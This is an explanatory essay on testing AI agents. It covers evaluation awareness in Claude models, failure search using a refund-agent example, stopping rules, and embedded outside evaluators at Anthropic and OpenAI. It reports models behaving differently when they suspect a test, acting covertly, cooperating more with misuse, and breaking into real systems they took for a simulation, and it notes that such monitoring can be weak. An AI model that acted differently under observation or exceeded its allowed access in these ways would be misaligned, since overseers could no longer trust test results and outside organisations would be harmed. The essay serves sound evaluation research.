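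To study a model's internal activity, researchers often train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. This means that a probe rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model can represent this distinction internally without using it.

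The published rates of evaluation awareness in Claude models come from several methods. Fortune (2025) reported how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested. RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) describes an Anthropic tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, gives a rate based on internal signs. The newest figures appear in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a critique of the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card.

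| Model and setting | What counted as awareness | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, audits | stated suspicion | about 13% |
| Claude, a set of coding problems | suspicion in translated internal activity | 26% |
| Claude, real conversations | suspicion in translated internal activity | under 1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, audits | internal signs | about 29% |
| Claude Opus 5, audits | internal signs linked to a choice | 32% |
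| Claude Mythos 5.1, audits | internal signs linked to a choice | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, audits | internal signs linked to a choice | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, audits | internal signs linked to a choice | 43% |

Only rows that use the same measure can be compared. The last four suggest that the problem is growing. The second and third matter most to whether test results carry over, because they show that the model's internal state differs between tests and real use. According to RoboRhythms, none of the model's suspicion in the coding problems appeared in its visible reasoning, so a tester who read only transcripts would have reported none.

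### Does recognition change what the agent does?

A high rate of test awareness would do little harm if the agent behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test. Anthropic's measure for Mythos 5.2 counts a transcript only if a judge links the model's awareness to a concrete choice, so some effect on behaviour is part of the definition. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The 43 per cent could include a transcript in which the model refused to commit fraud because it suspected a test, and another in which it only wrote a shorter answer.

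Testing whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour requires an experiment that alters that awareness and leaves the task unchanged. Results so far conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* lists several such experiments. Abdelnabi and Salem shifted models' internal sense of being tested, and safety-related behaviour changed by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model. Schoen and colleagues added and removed remarks about testing in models' reasoning, which changed how often the models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes in open-weight reasoning models and found small effects at most.

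In Claude models, suppressing awareness of being tested has generally made behaviour somewhat worse. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that suppression raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour from 0 to between 1 and 9 per cent. For Claude Mythos Preview, the notes on its system card describe more cooperation with misuse but limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Its rates still stayed below those of two earlier, unaltered models. The tests seem to have overstated these models' safety, though at least some of that safety seems real. However, suppressing internal activity can also disturb a model in other ways.

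The disagreement may arise partly because awareness of being tested has several parts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues showing that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That decision was defensible for an evaluator that could not measure the effect of this recognition.

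Believing it is in a test can also make an agent less careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The incidents show that an agent can dangerously mistake real systems for a test, but not what the models would have done had they known the systems were real.

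Suppose the shop runs 100 test conversations without a wrongful payment, and the agent recognises 43 of them as tests. If recognising a test always makes the agent behave, only the other 57 conversations are evidence about real use. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 5.3 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

That correction is modest, but it assumes that the agent is equally likely to recognise dangerous and harmless conversations as tests. If it recognises every conversation that combines an old policy, a time-out and a hurried customer, the remaining 57 contain no danger, and finding no failures in them is no evidence that the agent is safe in the dangerous ones. For the same reason, the Mythos Preview notes are only partly right to suggest that the roughly 71 per cent of audits without awareness give a more reliable signal, since those audits may be the mild ones.

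The shop can't read the activations of its supplier's model, but it can run an inexpensive experiment. It makes two versions of each dangerous condition, one with an obvious clue that it is a test, such as the order number TEST-001, and one with a normal order number. If the agent makes wrong payments less often with the clue, recognizing a test changes its behavior, and the other clean results deserve less trust. If the rates match, the result is harder to interpret, because both versions may already look like tests to the agent.

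### METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has to make the same judgement about far more capable systems. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents.

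The independent evaluator METR reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

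The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change. Part of the criticism had already appeared in March, in the call for deeper work on evaluation awareness in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

A tester can try a method on a model with a known fault to partly check whether it would detect a higher risk. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting its internal activations then made it behave in the test as it did with real users. This is encouraging, but the researchers built the fault themselves, and one that arises by accident in ordinary training could be harder to expose.

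### When the search heads for strange conditions

A fixed scenario stays as odd as its author made it, but the scenarios in a search can become odder with each round. The search keeps whatever raises its score, so nothing limits the oddness unless the score also accounts for plausibility.

Suppose the refund agent had a second weakness: it pays 90 per cent of the time when a customer claims to be the shop's owner running a secret drill. That happens in one conversation in ten million. The known weakness occurs in one in 10,000, and there the agent pays half the time. A search for the highest failure probability f(x) will settle on the secret drill. The shop could instead tell the search to ignore any condition rarer than a chosen limit:

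| Rarest condition allowed | What the search returns |
|---|---|
| No limit | the secret drill |
| 1 in 1 million | the known weakness |
| 1 in 1,000 | nothing |

The strictest limit would hide a real danger, because an outage could make the known weakness occur in one conversation in 200. A yearly average is therefore a poor basis for the limit. Ranking conditions by p(x) × f(x) avoids a sharp cut-off and gives the known weakness more than 500 times the drill's score, but it also relies on yearly averages.

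For free text, nobody has a reliable estimate of p(x), so a tester might use a realism score instead. Given Kissane and colleagues' results, a search that rejected everything with a win rate under 10 per cent would have discarded their original shutdown scenario and kept the rewritten one, which seems right. But the realism judge also gave low scores to real harmful conversations, so the same rule could discard conditions that had actually occurred. A search rewarded for realism will also find conditions that the judge wrongly rates as realistic.

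Evaluation awareness, an agent's recognition that it is being tested, complicates this further. If an agent is more careful when it recognises a test, it will fail less often in conditions that look like tests, and the search will drift towards realistic conditions without being steered there. An agent that becomes careless instead will draw the search towards conditions that look like a game. The shop's experiment with the order number would help show which to expect.

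It is probably best to use a loose limit that blocks only nonsense during the search, and to judge realism afterwards. The tester can then investigate each failure by replacing its strange details with ordinary ones from the logs, one at a time, and rerunning the test after each change. The agent may also pay when an ordinary customer says that a manager has already approved the refund, a claim customers make every week. If the payments stop once the secret drill is removed, the shop can give that failure low priority. For failures that persist, the shop can restore a real conversation to the moment before the agent decided and let the agent continue with the stand-in payment tool. Everything the agent has read by then came from a real customer and a real system, so it has little reason to suspect a test.

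## How can fixed tests and failure search be combined for one agent?

Fixed tests, sampled changes and failure search each miss something, so the shop has to divide its testing budget among them. Say it can afford 2,000 runs of the refund agent before it releases a new version:

| Part | Runs | What it can decide | What it can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | 400 | whether this version does worse than the last on known cases | whether the agent is safe anywhere else |
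| Sampled perturbations | 600 | which changes do most harm in ordinary business | whether rare combinations are dangerous |
| Failure search | 700 | whether a named failure can happen | how often it will happen |
| Confirming and estimating | 300 | what causes a known failure, and how common it is | how common undiscovered failures are |

### The fixed core and the sampled changes

The core has 40 conditions, and every version of the agent runs ten times in each. The agent should pay the refund in only half of them. The repeats matter because an agent may treat identical requests differently. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts, and classes this as a security weakness even without an attacker.

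If the agent makes no wrongful payment in its 200 runs on forbidden claims, its average failure rate over those 20 conditions is probably below 1.5 per cent. The core is therefore good at stopping a version that has become clearly worse. It can't find the agent's hidden weakness, because nobody has yet written a test for that combination.

For the sampled part, the shop draws 300 conversations at random from its logs. It runs each one twice, once as it happened and once with one of the five parts of the condition changed, which gives 60 pairs for each part. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.4, an effect smaller than about 10 points could be due to chance. The 300 unchanged runs also give a rough upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary business. If none of them fails, the rate is probably below 1 per cent, but that limit is 200 times the failure rate the hidden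 weakness causes. A sample of 300 has only a 3 per cent chance of including the dangerous combination.

### The search

The first 64 search runs use the list that covers every combination of three settings. Four of those tests combine the outdated policy with a time-out, and one of the four also has a hurried customer. In that test, the agent wrongly pays half the time. In the other three, it waits to pay, and the log shows this. The search then tries every change of one setting to those three tests, which takes 45 runs. Three of the 45 add the hurried customer. Together with the original test, that makes four runs that could each produce a wrongful payment, and at least one does 94 per cent of the time.

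The shop uses 31 of the remaining 591 runs on a copy of the agent with a planted failure, to check that the search and the judge work. It uses 260 on tests in which a language model makes up the customers and documents, and 100 on tests in which a second model from a different supplier does the same. It holds back the last 200 until it has made a repair.

### What to do with a failure

The search keeps the conditions with the worst scores, and some of those scores were bad only by chance. The shop therefore runs the condition 20 more times with fresh randomness and ignores the original score. If the agent pays in 10 of the 20 runs, the true rate is probably between 27 and 73 per cent. If it never pays in those runs, the shop should still record the failure as rare, because the first payment did happen.

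**Find the smallest cause.** The failing condition may contain settings that have nothing to do with the failure. Here it also had a long earlier conversation and a payment limit of $1,000. The shop returns each setting to normal in turn and runs the agent ten times:

| Setting returned to normal | Wrongful payments in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Policy document | 0 |
| Payment tool | 0 |
| Customer pressure | 0 |
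| Earlier history | 6 |
| Permission to pay | 4 |

Ten clean runs are convincing here because the agent normally pays half the time, so ten clean runs in a row would happen by chance about once in a thousand attempts. If the failure happened 10 per cent of the time, the shop would need 29 clean runs to be 95 per cent confident.

History and permission each look irrelevant, but either might be enough to cause the failure without the other, so the shop also returns both to normal together for ten runs. It then tries 20 differently worded hurried customers, in case the agent was reacting to one phrase. These checks use 100 of the 300 runs, and a second type of failure would need about 100 more. The shop uses the other 200 to estimate how often the known weakness will occur, using importance sampling.

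Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, propose that a report on an attack should give the attacker's capabilities, the behaviour, how reliably it recurs, the objective it violates, the damage and a recommended fix. Someone else can then use the report to check whether the fix worked. The refund agent's weakness needs no attacker, so the shop would replace the attacker's capabilities with a note of who or what controls each setting.

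Changing any one of the three settings stops the payments, so the shop has three possible repairs. It can't make customers patient, and it may not be able to prevent time-outs. It can update the policy document, but the document will go out of date again. The most durable repair is a date check on the manual form.

The shop adds the reduced condition, with only the three settings that matter, to the core tests and runs it ten times with each future version. Ten runs would almost certainly reveal the weakness if it returned at its old strength.

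After a repair, the shop should search again near the condition that failed, because passing the old case shows only that the repair works there, as KataGo's developers found. For the refund agent, 15 conditions differ from the repaired one in a single setting and 90 differ in two, so the 200 runs held back can cover nearly all of them twice. The shop should use some of those runs to try to break the repair itself. For example, if the form accepts whatever purchase date the agent enters, a hurried customer might lead the agent to enter a false one.

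### When to stop searching

A search could go on for ever, but the failures it has already found give some idea of how many kinds remain. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If a search has found N failures, and n₁ of them are of types seen only once, the chance that the next failure is a new type is about

n₁ / N.

Suppose the first proposer's 260 runs produced 40 failures, and 3 of those were of types that appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is then 3/40, or 7.5 per cent. This works because if we treat each of the 40 failures in turn as the latest one found, 3 of them are unlike any of the other 39. Three such failures in 260 runs also suggest that finding the next new type would take roughly 90 more runs.

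The estimate is rough, since one more single find would have made it 10 per cent. It assumes the failures are independent, so the shop should count only one from each restart of the search and leave out the proposer's variations on it. The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. A failure with a customer rushing to catch a flight and one with a customer rushing to a party should count as the same type if the agent pays by the same route for the same reason.

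More importantly, the 7.5 per cent applies only to that search method. If the proposer never writes a customer who speaks Portuguese, failures that require one aren't counted. This is why the second proposer gets 100 runs. After Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic similarly said that no single team can explore all the useful tests, VentureBeat reported.

The shop could stop the open search when all three of these are true:

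- the search has found the planted failure, and the judge has flagged it;
- the estimated chance that the next failure is a new type is below 10 per cent;
- the second proposer has found no serious type that the first one missed.

The developer should release the agent only when every serious failure has been fixed and each fix has held up in a search of similar conditions. If the money runs out first, the developer should report that the search was unfinished. If the search finds only the planted failure, it gives no Good–Turing estimate, so finding that failure is the main evidence that the search could find any.

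### Comparing two agents

The shop may also want to know whether a rival supplier's agent is safer. It would be natural to run the rival on the failures it has already found, but this is unfair to the current agent. Imagine two agents that each fail in 50 of the 1,024 conditions, with 10 of those conditions in common. They are equally safe if all conditions are equally likely. A search on each agent collects 20 of its failures, and the shop replays both sets on both agents:

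| Where the failures came from | Current agent fails | Rival fails |
|---|---|---|
| Search on the current agent | 20 of 20 | about 4 of 20 |
| Search on the rival | about 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The two rows together show that the agents have mostly different weaknesses, while the top row alone would make the rival look five times safer. If the current agent had failed on 15 of the rival's 20, it would share most of the rival's known weaknesses and have many of its own. That would be some evidence in the rival's favour, provided both searches had the same budget, starting points and judge. The shop should rerun every condition on both agents, since the original scores favour whichever agent the search wasn't fitted to. Differential stress testing searches directly for conditions where only one of the two fails.

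The core and the sampled conversations are better for an overall ranking because the shop chose them without looking at either agent's failures. But Princeton University researchers found that even when two models have the same accuracy, one may fail on the same few tasks every time while the other fails on different tasks in each run. The shop could send the first model's difficult tasks to staff, but it couldn't do the same for the second.

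### Hidden conditions and what to publish

A supplier that knows the core can tune its agent to pass, so the shop could hide 20 of the 40 conditions. Each quarter it could replace five of the hidden ones and publish those it retires. It could still compare results with the previous quarter's on the other 15 hidden conditions.

Keeping tests secret prevents outsiders from correcting them, as the Federal Reserve dispute also showed. A checker that wrongly counts a forbidden refund as approved could distort the results for months. Under this rotation, every hidden condition becomes public within a year, which would at least limit how long an error lasts. The shop should also keep the exact steps for reproducing an unrepaired failure private, since a fraudster could use them.

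Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement. She also notes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. These two points conflict, because publishing every test would make gaming easier. Delayed publication is a reasonable compromise for a business with little to keep secret, but AI companies have more. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and proposes letting outside evaluators see it and publish their conclusions.

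### What outside evaluators could see in late 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic began letting six METR staff work in its offices and use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, although it could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

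Redactions can still remove most of what a reader would need. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much is missing. But they have to trust METR's interpretation of the missing evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

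OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four assessors. The terms come from the assessors' own announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from the passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
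|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | models' internal activity during training | mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings published |
| METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
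| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks; a handful of models; no published results on internal-only models |

METR's terms come closest to allowing a failure search, because METR can revise its searches and experiments as results come in. Transluce will mostly review tests that OpenAI designed, though it can also run some of its own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes assessors who choose their own methods for testing a developer's safety claims. A failure search requires that freedom, because an assessor who has to agree every condition in advance is running a fixed test.

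Critics say the access falls well short of the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers can then tell a clean result from an incomplete search.

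There is a good argument for involving assessors early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the recent incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. But the shop could not learn from any amount of access to the model's developer how its own agent behaves when the payment tool times out. It will have to test the complete agent itself or pay someone independent of its supplier to do it. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, warned that such testing is still expensive.

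### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission (2025) released a code of practice for general-purpose AI that sets out how developers should test their models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary. Its safety chapter concerns only the few companies that make the most advanced models, so the code places no duties on the shop, although it may apply to the company that made the agent's model.

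According to the chapter, evaluations should be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Its examples for internal validity include using large enough samples, keeping test data out of training, and repeating tests under different conditions while varying individual parts. For external validity, a developer might document how the test environment differs from the real world and how diverse it is. Independent outsiders might repeat a result to show that it is reproducible. A good fixed core of tests and a perturbation suite would cover much of this.

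The requirement closest to failure search concerns *elicitation*, which means drawing out what a model can or tends to do. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), developers must use state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. A developer that only ran a fixed list of tests would struggle to show that it had met this requirement. However, the summary gives examples such as better tools, prompts and fine-tuning, and leaves the choice of method open.

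The code also requires independent outside evaluators with adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers are exempt if they can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts or if the model is comparably safe to one already assessed.

The second exception relies partly on fixed tests. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences. The developer must also not foresee any materially different risk scenario or know of any difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. But a developer that hasn't searched for a difference is unlikely to know of one. Before claiming the exception, a developer could check for differences with little effort by replaying each model's known failures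 on the other.
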